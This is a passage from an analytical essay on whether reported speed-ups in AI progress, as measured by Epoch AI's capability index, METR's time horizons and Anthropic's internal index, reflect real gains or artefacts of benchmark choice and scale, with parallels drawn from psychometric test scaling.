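independent benchmarks. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.0. With ECI's current 59 benchmarks it is 3.2, and no number of benchmarks can raise it above 3.3. Adding benchmarks removes the errors that are peculiar to each one but leaves the errors that they share.

Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of different AI benchmarks are correlated. The rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks doesn't measure this, because accurate measures of the same ability should agree even if their errors are unrelated.

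Benchmarks are likely to share some mistakes, because most of their makers write problems near the level of current models. Vaintrob points out that if released models were clustered at certain levels of capability, a huge collection of benchmarks would have too many problems around those levels. ECI's slopes can correct for this where a benchmark's curve is close to logistic, but not where many benchmarks' curves depart from that shape in the same direction.

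Ho and colleagues refitted their data 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks. The median pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark determines the trend. A distortion shared by all the benchmarks would be present in every subset, so this test can't rule one out.

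Developers may tune their models to the benchmarks they report publicly. Ho and colleagues tested for this shared bias using benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers had reported and from those they had not. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the average pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so tuning may not be the cause.

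The way problems are grouped into benchmarks also affects a combined index. MMLU's 14,042 questions enter ECI as a single score, and so do the 41 private problems in version 2 of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would give its problems about twice the weight, even though no model had answered any new questions. Epoch AI's list has separate entries for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, and for two editions each of ARC-AGI and of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Fitting the index to results on individual problems would remove this arbitrariness, but many benchmark makers do not publish those results.

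Vaintrob also worries that a larger mixture of benchmarks makes it harder to know what the index measures. She is somewhat more optimistic about looking for patterns across sets of narrow benchmarks, where a reader can at least tell which skill improved.

### More than one kind of capability

ECI gives each model a single score, so it leaves out differences captured by "Claudiness", a second dimension that Epoch AI found in its data. The benchmarks that most favour Claude-like models on this dimension include The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and OSUniverse, which tests computer use. Those that count most strongly in the other direction include VideoMME, which tests video understanding, and FrontierMath's Tier 4.

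Ho and colleagues' prediction errors show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

If models differ in more than one way, ECI depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes. Adding several hard programming benchmarks would raise the ECI scores of the models best at programming, even if no model had changed. The current list includes programming and agent benchmarks that were not in the 2025 paper, such as DeepSWE, FrontierCode and APEX-Agents. These additions may make the index more relevant to how people now use AI, but they also change what it measures.

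Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Readers can use these versions to see whether a model is unusually strong in one field, but not whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

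No single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with a single ability.

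Estimating the extra abilities requires far more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The runs converged on one set only after the Policy Lab added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Those four put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence, while the rest put them above.

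## Two reported speed-ups in AI progress, and whether the measures could have produced them

Epoch AI and METR have each used a capability index to report that AI progress almost doubled in pace. Epoch AI dates one speed-up to the spring of 2024, and METR found another at Anthropic, starting around October 2025. The tests changed along with the models in both periods, and new problems that happen to suit new models can make steady progress look faster.

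### The 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a new record on release and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for where the lines meet. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

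Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used measures of fit that penalize extra parameters. Two lines still scored better, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 on the Akaike information criterion, and they scored better on that criterion in 90% of 2,000 random redraws of the data. The size and date of the change are much less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller and later change, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

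In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later models' results. For ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually. Frequent releases can look like fast progress, but the result held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases.

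By September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The two rates cover different periods, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The lower rate is also an average of two very different years. The non-reasoning record rose 0.3 points in the first year, from GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.5 in February 2024, and 11.1 points in the second, to GPT-4.5's 137.6 in February 2025. Non-reasoning models seem to have sped up too, which fits a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

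The slow progress in the first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If GPT-4's true score were 121 and the other scores were right, non-reasoning models would have gained nearly 6 points that year, about half their gain the following year.

### Whether new benchmarks tilted the index

Lewis's rival explanation is that adding new benchmarks to ECI may have tilted its measure of general capability towards the skills that were improving fastest. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best.

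Suppose models have two skills. Older benchmarks test general knowledge, which improves by one unit a year throughout. Newer benchmarks test reasoning, which improves by one unit a year until 2024 and by three units a year after that. An index based on the older benchmarks until 2024, and on both kinds equally afterwards, rises by one unit a year and then by two, so it shows the pace doubling. The older benchmarks alone would show no change in pace, and the newer ones alone a tripling.

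Such a tilt would affect the fitted slopes. In the example, models gain three units of reasoning for every two units of the index, so scores on the newer benchmarks climb unusually steeply against the index, and the fit would give those benchmarks a high discrimination. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty that Ho and colleagues' method puts on large values, the ratio is about 2.

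A benchmark can also have high discrimination because its problems are similar in difficulty. ECI is designed to correct for this, but the correction works only if the fitted slopes are right. ECI divides a gain in log-odds by the slope to get the gain in capability. If the newer benchmarks' slopes should be 2 and the penalty keeps them at 1.5, the calculated gains are a third too large. Correcting this would lower Epoch AI's speed-up from 1.85 to roughly 1.4, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

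Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive and acknowledges that the change also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. His explanation is compatible with a real speed-up in some skills, and in the example, progress in reasoning did triple. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics and programming could accept the tilt and still conclude that AI began improving faster in 2024. The tilt weakens the broader claim that AI sped up in general, because that claim depends on how much weight reasoning gets.

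The speed-up among non-reasoning models can't come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. It also means that reasoning models were probably not the only cause of the overall speed-up. Lewis could reply that developers were already training non-reasoning models on more mathematics and code, so the new benchmarks would have favoured those models too.

### The join between METR's short and long tasks

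METR's time horizons look like independent support for the 2024 speed-up, because METR gives all models the same tasks regardless of when they were released, but Lewis argues that the task set has a similar flaw. It joins two benchmarks end to end, the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones. He found that models' raw scores rise faster over time once they pass about 25%, which is roughly the point where models have no SWAA tasks left to solve.

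Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. A model that completes a single step 95% of the time will complete all 20 steps of a task 36% of the time, if the steps are independent. If it improves to 97% per step, its single-step score rises by only 2 points, while its 20-step score rises from 36% to 54%. In log-odds, the gain on the 20-step task is 1.4 times the gain on a single step. Models improving at a steady pace would therefore seem to improve faster as they moved from SWAA to HCAST.

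Lewis points to two other signs of a difference in discrimination. METR's formula predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve, and a fit to HCAST alone gives a steeper trend than a fit to all the tasks. The difference could also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls if its failures on short tasks are changed to successes. Without those failures, the fitted curve can follow the steeper pattern of the longer tasks.

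The timing roughly fits this explanation. In the older METR results that Epoch AI tabulates, GPT-4 averaged 36% in March 2023, so models had passed 25% well before 2024. But SWAA made up 66 of the 170 tasks in that older set, compared with 66 of 228 now, so the join between SWAA and the other tasks would have been near 39% if every task counted equally. The best models were near that level just before the apparent speed-up, scoring between 36% and 40% from March 2023 to April 2024 and then reaching 48% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

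ECI also barely rose between March 2023 and early 2024, although it has no join at that point. This suggests that the leading models improved little in that period, and that the METR trend would have had some bend even without the join.

METR's horizons closely match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which suggests that uneven spacing of the tasks at the join did little to distort METR's trend. The match doesn't settle whether HCAST tasks also discriminate more sharply.

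A direct test would be to look for the 2024 bend using only HCAST tasks. If the bend remained, the join could not be the cause. The steeper HCAST trend that Lewis cites isn't evidence of such a bend, because a line can be steeper throughout without bending in 2024.

If Lewis is right about both measures, their agreement adds little evidence that AI progress sped up. Both moved from older, less discriminating tests to newer, more discriminating ones as the leading models improved, and that change could have produced the speed-up in both.

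### Tests of the 2024 speed-up

Testing every model on the same problems avoids any effect from adding new benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with the second version of WeirdML. It built an index from the results on individual questions, correcting for guessing and for questions with a maximum score below 100%. A single straight line predicted this index best, with no sign of a speed-up.

Lewis treats WeirdML as something like a control, since it is a single benchmark with low discrimination and no newer tests added that could skew its trend. Epoch AI suggests that the trend may instead be steady because developers have not focused their recent training on the kind of work WeirdML tests, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The steady trend is consistent with both explanations. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning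 models, which is too little to detect a modest change of pace.

The mathematics index is more informative. Epoch AI built it from results on individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME contest and the MathArena collection. Each question had its own difficulty and discrimination, so a steep benchmark did not have to share a slope with a shallow one. Progress still sped up, and a shift from general knowledge to reasoning subjects can't explain this because all the questions are about mathematics.

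Lewis replies that MATH Level 5 is older than the other main sets and discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply. He also thinks the bend in the mathematics index is smaller than the one in ECI, as his account predicts, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. A shift from routine problems to long ones could still skew even an index limited to mathematics. Even so, this index is the best evidence that at least part of the speed-up was real.

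Another useful test would be to refit ECI without the benchmarks released from 2024 on, but Epoch AI's three analyses do not report such a refit. Ho and colleagues' refits on random subsets are not a substitute, because nearly every subset mixes old and new benchmarks. Models had nearly saturated older benchmarks such as MMLU by 2024, so a refit on those benchmarks would show little about the models of 2025, but it could still show whether progress sped up during 2024. Epoch AI also has not reported how the 2024 break changes under another link function.

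Epoch AI draws a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. The measures that show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Lewis's account implies something similar, although he would add that the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of benchmarks.

### METR's study of Anthropic

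The second reported speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published their findings on 5 November. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

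Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

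The exact ratio matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public report from that month understated the acceleration. A modest distortion in the index could lead the company to misjudge whether it has reached the threshold.

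The ratio of 1.9 doesn't depend on AECI's zero or unit, but it assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as one gained in 2024. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, adds that the estimate varied beyond the confidence interval under other methods.

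METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which connects the two reported speed-ups. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. On ECI, the first six months of that earlier period came before the 2024 speed-up. At Epoch AI's two rates, the average pace over the period would be 13.7 points a year, compared with 15.5 after the break. If the same were true of Anthropic's models, a 1.9-fold speed-up over the full period would be only 1.7-fold over the pace after April 2024, and the difference would come from counting the first speed-up again.

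### Unreleased models and a check on public ones

METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. The documentation for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

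Including unreleased models captures the latest progress, but it works only if all the models have comparable dates. Suppose an analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, two months before release. Fourteen months of progress would then appear to take twelve, which would raise the apparent pace by a sixth.

Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, the model class that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises two doubts about that jump. Anthropic may tune its models more to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate their scores on its own index. Leaked information suggests that Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. A larger model can be a real improvement, but if the increase in size was a one-off, the faster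 pace may not last.

Epoch AI's public index provides a check on both doubts because Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks. The table uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, plus the score of 174 it reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The last column compares each pace with the pace in the first row.

| Claude models compared | ECI points gained | Points a year | Relative pace |
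|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 20.4 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5 (July 2026) | 14.7 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.6 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 27.1 | 24.4 | 1.9 |

The last row gives the same ratio as METR's study, but it includes no unreleased models and does not rely on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. However, the ratio depends on the new Mythos class, which includes Claude Fable. The pace up to Opus 5, which is not in that class, is only 1.4 times the earlier one.

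A single step up in size doesn't explain everything either. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 are in the same size class, yet the score rose by 11.5 points in the five months between them, or about 27 points a year. Even if Fable 5's true score were at the top of its 90% interval, the pace would be about 20 points a year. Each figure compares only two models, and Epoch AI may have refitted the index between September and November, so the figures are much less precise than their decimal places imply.

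Fable 5.2's score of 174 is also high for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to models released up to June, projected 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The score is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. It is just inside the interval, so a single record like this is some evidence of a speed-up but could still come from ordinary variation around a steady trend.

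Lee described a similar problem in April, when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that he could not tell whether progress had accelerated or the measurement was a statistical artefact. Several later models above the old trend would be much stronger evidence of acceleration than one.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

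METR also looked at how Anthropic does its research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers this number very uncertain.

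A plausible cause makes a real speed-up more likely, but the direct evidence of its size is weak. In informal company Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

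Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates what the increase implies for research, using several standard economic models and assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of the models, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

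Kwa's figure is a useful complement to AECI because it doesn't depend on how a benchmark spaces its problems. But it measures what goes into research, while AECI tries to measure the result. Experiments also need computing power, so progress may not speed up as much as researchers' output does. If progress grew with the square root of that output, for example, doubling the output would make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The eightfold rise in code uses 2021 to 2024 as its baseline, so some of it came before October 2025.

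Revenue is another measure that needs no benchmark, but its growth rate depends on the mix of companies in the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so overall growth moved towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger share of the total.

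Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The combined growth rate rises even though each company's growth rate stays constant. A capability index can accelerate in the same way if the skills that improve fastest gain weight over time.

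### Tests of the 2025–26 speed-up

The public check with ECI deals with one possible distortion, Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, but not with any that the two indices share. Both may have gained newer programming and agent benchmarks as models became better at such work. Refitting AECI with only the benchmarks Anthropic used in October 2025 would show how much those additions matter. Anthropic has not published this refit.

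The choice of link function could matter more here than in 2024, because the newest models are near the top of many benchmarks. For the pace to have been steady, each point gained since October 2025 would have to represent only about half as much progress as an earlier point. In the extreme case where all the recent gains came near the top of benchmarks and all the earlier ones in the middle, switching to the normal-curve link would lower the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.3, and switching to a linear link would erase it. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the index also includes harder benchmarks, but checking this requires the scores.

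Results on individual problems would be the most informative. If progress sped up across the board, models should have started improving faster on many kinds of problem, including old ones that earlier models often failed. If the speed-up appeared because the index had tilted, it should be concentrated in recently added problems. METR had access to internal benchmark scores and sample tasks, so it could investigate this further than outsiders can, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

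Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make its work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. That risk is a stronger reason to withhold research methods than to withhold the index's response curves or a refit on a fixed set of benchmarks, which would reveal much less about how Anthropic trains its models.

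## Which conclusions hold however the score axis is stretched

Both reported speed-ups compare how fast models improved at one level of capability with how fast they improved at a higher one. This comparison assumes that a point gained at the higher level represents as much progress as a point gained at the lower one, which the scores alone can't show. Many other claims about progress don't need this assumption. A claim doesn't need it if it stays true under every monotone transformation of the score, meaning any stretching or compressing of the axis that keeps the scores in the same order.

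Stretching the score axis means replacing each score s with G(s), where G is any strictly increasing function. This keeps the scores in the same order but can change the gaps between them.

### Why a speed-up can turn into a slowdown

Suppose the best closed model scores 60% on a benchmark in January 2024, 80% in January 2025 and 92% in January 2026. The yearly gain falls from 20 points to 12, so progress seems to have slowed.

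In log-odds, the three scores are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.44. The gains are 0.98 and then 1.06, so progress seems to have sped up slightly. Failure counts give a similar impression. The models failed 40 of every 100 problems, then 20, then 8, so failures halved in the first year and fell by a factor of 2.5 in the second.

This reversal is always possible because the two gains cover separate stretches of the axis, from 60 to 80 and from 80 to 92. A transformation can stretch one without changing the other, so it can make the second gain ten times as large as the first, or a tenth as large. If a score rises every year, then whether progress appears to speed up or slow down depends on how the axis is stretched.

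If one gain contains another, it is the larger of the two however the axis is stretched. A developer whose best model goes from 60% to 92% in a year has made more progress than one whose best model goes from 65% to 85%, because the first gain includes all of the second. A score that stays at 80% for a year is also flat on any axis, so if it then rises, progress has sped up on every axis.

### Time lags and speeds at the same level

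Suppose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reach 60% on the same benchmark in October 2024 and 80% in July 2025. The table compares claims about the two groups on both axes. The last two rows use 99% as the goal, and the last row uses 60% as the starting point.

| Claim | In points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' gains in 2024 and 2025 | 20, then 12 | 0.98, then 1.06 |
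| Open-weight models' lag at 60% | 9 months | 9 months |
| Open-weight models' lag at 80% | 6 months | 6 months |
| Open-weight models' speed from 60% to 80%, relative to closed models' | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Time for closed models to go from 92% to 99% at their 2025 pace | 7 months | 2 years |
| Closed models' share of the way to the goal in January 2026 | 82% | 49% |

The lags don't change because they are differences between dates. If group A first reaches score s on date T_A(s), it reaches the transformed score G(s) on that same date. The lag of group B behind group A at that score is

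L(s) = T_B(s) − T_A(s),

and re-marking the axis changes neither date.

The speed ratio holds for a related reason. When group A passes capability C, its score rises at S′(C) × dC_A/dt, where S′(C) is the slope of the benchmark's response curve at C. When group B later passes C, its score rises at S′(C) × dC_B/dt. Dividing one rate by the other cancels S′(C) and leaves the ratio of how fast the two groups gain capability. A smooth transformation of the score multiplies both rates by the same number, which also cancels.

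Lags and speeds are both calculated from the dates when each group reached each score. Closed models took 12 months to go from 60% to 80% and open-weight models took 9, so open-weight models were 1.33 times as fast and their lag fell by three months. A lag that shrinks as the score rises means that the followers are moving from one score to the next faster than the leaders did.

This doesn't mean that the followers are improving faster than the leaders are now. Suppose that closed models are at 90% and gaining 12 points a year, while open-weight models are at 50% and gaining 30. In points, the open-weight models are improving 2.5 times as fast. In log-odds, the closed models are faster, gaining 1.33 a year compared with 1.20 for the open-weight models. A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability grows if the leaders have sped up enough, but whether they have depends on the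 axis.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast depends on how the score axis is stretched, because it compares one developer's speed at two different levels. Comparing Anthropic's speed at each level with that of a rival that later passed both would help only partly. If Anthropic was as fast as the rival at the lower level and twice as fast at the higher one, it sped up relative to the rival, but that could be because the rival slowed down.

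On Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), non-reasoning models were at most about five months behind reasoning models at a score of about 137. The reasoning model o1-mini, which came out in September 2024, has about that score, and GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, reached 137.6 in February 2025. The five-month limit holds however the ECI scale is stretched.

Measurement error can still change a lag, by the size of the error divided by the number of points the record gains per year. The non-reasoning record was rising by about 11 points a year, so each point of error moves the lag by about a month. If o1-mini's true score were 133, the bottom of its 90% interval, the lag would be close to zero. Where a score curve is nearly flat, a small error can move a lag by years.

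### Averages and medians

Stretching the score axis can change which of two averages is higher. Suppose one company's two models both score 80%, while another's score 60% and 98%. The first company has the higher average in percentages, 80% against 79%. In log-odds, the second company has the higher average, 2.15 against 1.39, because the step from 80% to 98% is much larger on that scale than the step from 60% to 80%.

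If one company's best model beats the other's best, its second-best beats the other's second-best, and so on, it has the higher average however the score axis is stretched. In the example, each company has the better model at one rank, so which average is higher depends on the spacing of the axis.

Stevens used the same test to decide which statistics suit which scales. Any transformation that keeps the order leaves the same case in the middle of a ranking, so the median is valid on an ordinal scale. A case at the mean generally stays there only if the transformation multiplies every value by a constant and adds another constant. Stevens also warned that interpolating between two values to find a median assumes equal spacing. With an even number of models, naming the two middle ones is therefore safer than averaging their scores.

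### One ability and one fixed test

The lags and speed ratios rely on the assumption that the benchmark measures one ability. If it measures two, such as mathematics and programming, changing the mix of problems can reverse the models' ranking, which no monotone transformation of the scores can do. A new mix can also change which group is behind and by how long.

Open-weight and closed models must also have the same response curve. If open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to a public benchmark, those models will reach 60% with less capability than the closed models needed. The measured lag will then be too short however the score axis is stretched, because S′(C) no longer cancels.

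Equal scores don't guarantee equal capability if the benchmark has a gap in difficulty, like the invented benchmark on which the score stayed at 50% for six years. A group could move through most of that gap without its score changing, so the lag at 50% would be weak evidence of which group was ahead.

The set of problems must also stay the same. The date when a model passed 50% on the corrected version of FrontierMath can't be compared with the date when another passed 50% on the old version, because passing 50% takes less capability on the corrected one. Refitting a combined index causes the same difficulty whenever it reorders the models.

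### The ability scale in school testing

Psychometricians have argued for decades about whether test scores have equal units. The dispute matters because some education systems judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise, which is called value-added assessment. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that these judgements require an interval scale, one with equal units, because they compare gains made from different starting scores.

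Psychometricians disagree about whether item response theory measures ability in equal units. Its ability scores don't depend on how hard a particular test is, as long as the test is neither far too easy nor far too hard for the pupil, and some psychometricians concluded that the scores have equal units. Ballou finds that others treat the scores as ordinal, think the scale is arbitrary even if it is an interval scale, or are unsure.

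The American psychometrician Frederic Lord showed how much freedom the data leave. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, examined six sets of test results and found that harder questions tended to discriminate more sharply. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale. Ballou gives one such transformation, in which an ability of θ becomes a number proportional to

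−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³.

This function always rises, so it keeps pupils in the same order. Once the question curves are adjusted to match, the rescaled model predicts every answer exactly as well as before. But abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 become −1.94, −1.24, −0.27, 1.15 and 3.20. A pupil who rose from −2 to 2 at one unit a year on the old scale gains 0.69 units in the first year on the new one and 2.05 in the last, about three times as much. Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either scale.

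Lewis doubted the 2024 speed-up partly because ECI's newer benchmarks also discriminate more sharply. But Lord's remedy, which would even out the 1.5-fold difference in discrimination, would make the speed-up larger. It would stretch the top of the scale by about the same factor. If all the gains after April 2024 fell in the stretched part, the speed-up would grow from 1.85-fold to about 2.8-fold, with no change in the underlying scores.

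### The case for equal units, and Michell's challenge

There is a serious argument that test results can sometimes define equal units. Suppose model B solves a hard problem as often as model A solves an easy one, and model C solves the hard problem as often as B solves the easy one. The steps from A to B and from B to C are then equal in the sense that each makes up for the same increase in difficulty.

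Ballou explains the conditions that turn this idea into a scale. First, problems must rank in the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, and test-takers must rank in the same order on every problem. Otherwise, the results don't even give a consistent order. Further conditions require the trade-offs between ability and difficulty to be consistent across all test-takers and problems. If they are, one can assign numbers so that the order of the chances of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Those numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which makes them an interval scale.

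Measuring steps by subtraction is partly a convention. If we exponentiate the numbers, as in the ECI example with λ, the steps from A to B and from B to C become equal ratios instead of equal differences. We can use the argument to identify which steps match, but we still have to decide that matching steps count as equal amounts.

AI benchmarks also seem to break the first condition, because their slopes differ. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, for example, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 135 but easier for a model with an ECI of 155.

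The psychologist Joel Michell challenges psychometrics as a whole on this point, arguing that whether an ability is a quantity, with amounts that can be added and compared, is an empirical question. Psychometricians usually assume that abilities are quantities when they choose a model, and then report the model's numbers as measurements. An ability might have an order without being a quantity. A model's good fit to the data wouldn't settle this, since Lord's transformed scale fits just as well as the original.

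One reply is that the model defines the ability, so there is no hidden quantity it could mismeasure. On this view, which Ballou calls operational measurement, researchers should choose whichever scale is most useful for their purpose, and asking which one is true makes no sense. Users of ECI can give the same reply, but "AI progress sped up" would then mean only that ECI rose faster. Anyone who wants the claim to mean more has to show that ECI's units matter for some purpose outside the index.

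Wendy Yen, a psychometrician whom Ballou quotes, thought the difficulty lies in the subject matter. A child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day and the meanings of groups of letters a third day. She asked how anyone could place such different achievements a certain number of units apart on one trait. The same question applies to a language model that first learns to write grammatical sentences and later to fix software.

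### Scales that join tests across school years

The problem is worst when testers try to measure growth over many years. Eight-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds can't usefully take the same test, so testers give neighbouring school years some questions in common and use those questions to put all the tests on one scale. Psychometricians call this vertical scaling. ECI links old and new benchmarks in much the same way, using models tested on both.

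One method, developed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, assumes that ability in each school year follows a bell curve. Suppose 50% of third-year pupils answer one question correctly and 16% answer a harder one correctly, while 79% and 50% of fourth-year pupils do. The two questions are then one standard deviation apart for the third year, but 0.8 standard deviations apart for the fourth. If the distance between the questions is the same for everyone, ability must be 1.25 times as spread out among the fourth-year pupils.

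If the third year's average is set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, the fourth year's average is 1. In the third year, a fairly weak pupil (at the 16th percentile) is at −1 and a fairly strong one (at the 84th) is at 1. In the fourth year, the pupils at those ranks are at −0.25 and 2.25. The gap has grown from 2 to 2.5, so the strong pupils seem to be getting further ahead.

Adding 3 to every ability and taking the logarithm keeps the order of all the pupils above −3. The gap then becomes 0.69 in the third year and 0.65 in the fourth, so the weak pupils seem to be catching up. The answers to the test questions are the same in both cases, but the assumption that ability follows a bell curve in each year has changed.

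Item response theory instead assumes a particular shape for each question's response curve. Pupils can appear to spread out or bunch together as they move through school, and their yearly growth can appear to increase or shrink, depending on which method testers use. The data provide little basis for choosing between the methods. If strong pupils improved and weak ones did not change, the gap between them would grow on every scale. In most schools both groups improve, so whether the gap grows can depend on the scale.

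Ballou thinks people are right to be suspicious when a scale contradicts common sense about how children learn. But common sense is a weak check, because people have no unit for learning either. Similarly, users who found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 smaller than ECI implies have no unit for capability, so their impression is a weak check on ECI.

### Percent proficient

American schools often report the percentage of pupils who score above a fixed cut-off for proficiency. This is nearly the reverse of a benchmark score, which counts the problems whose difficulty is below a model's level. Pupils bunched near the cut-off distort trends in the proficiency rate in the same way that problems bunched at one difficulty distort trends in benchmark scores.

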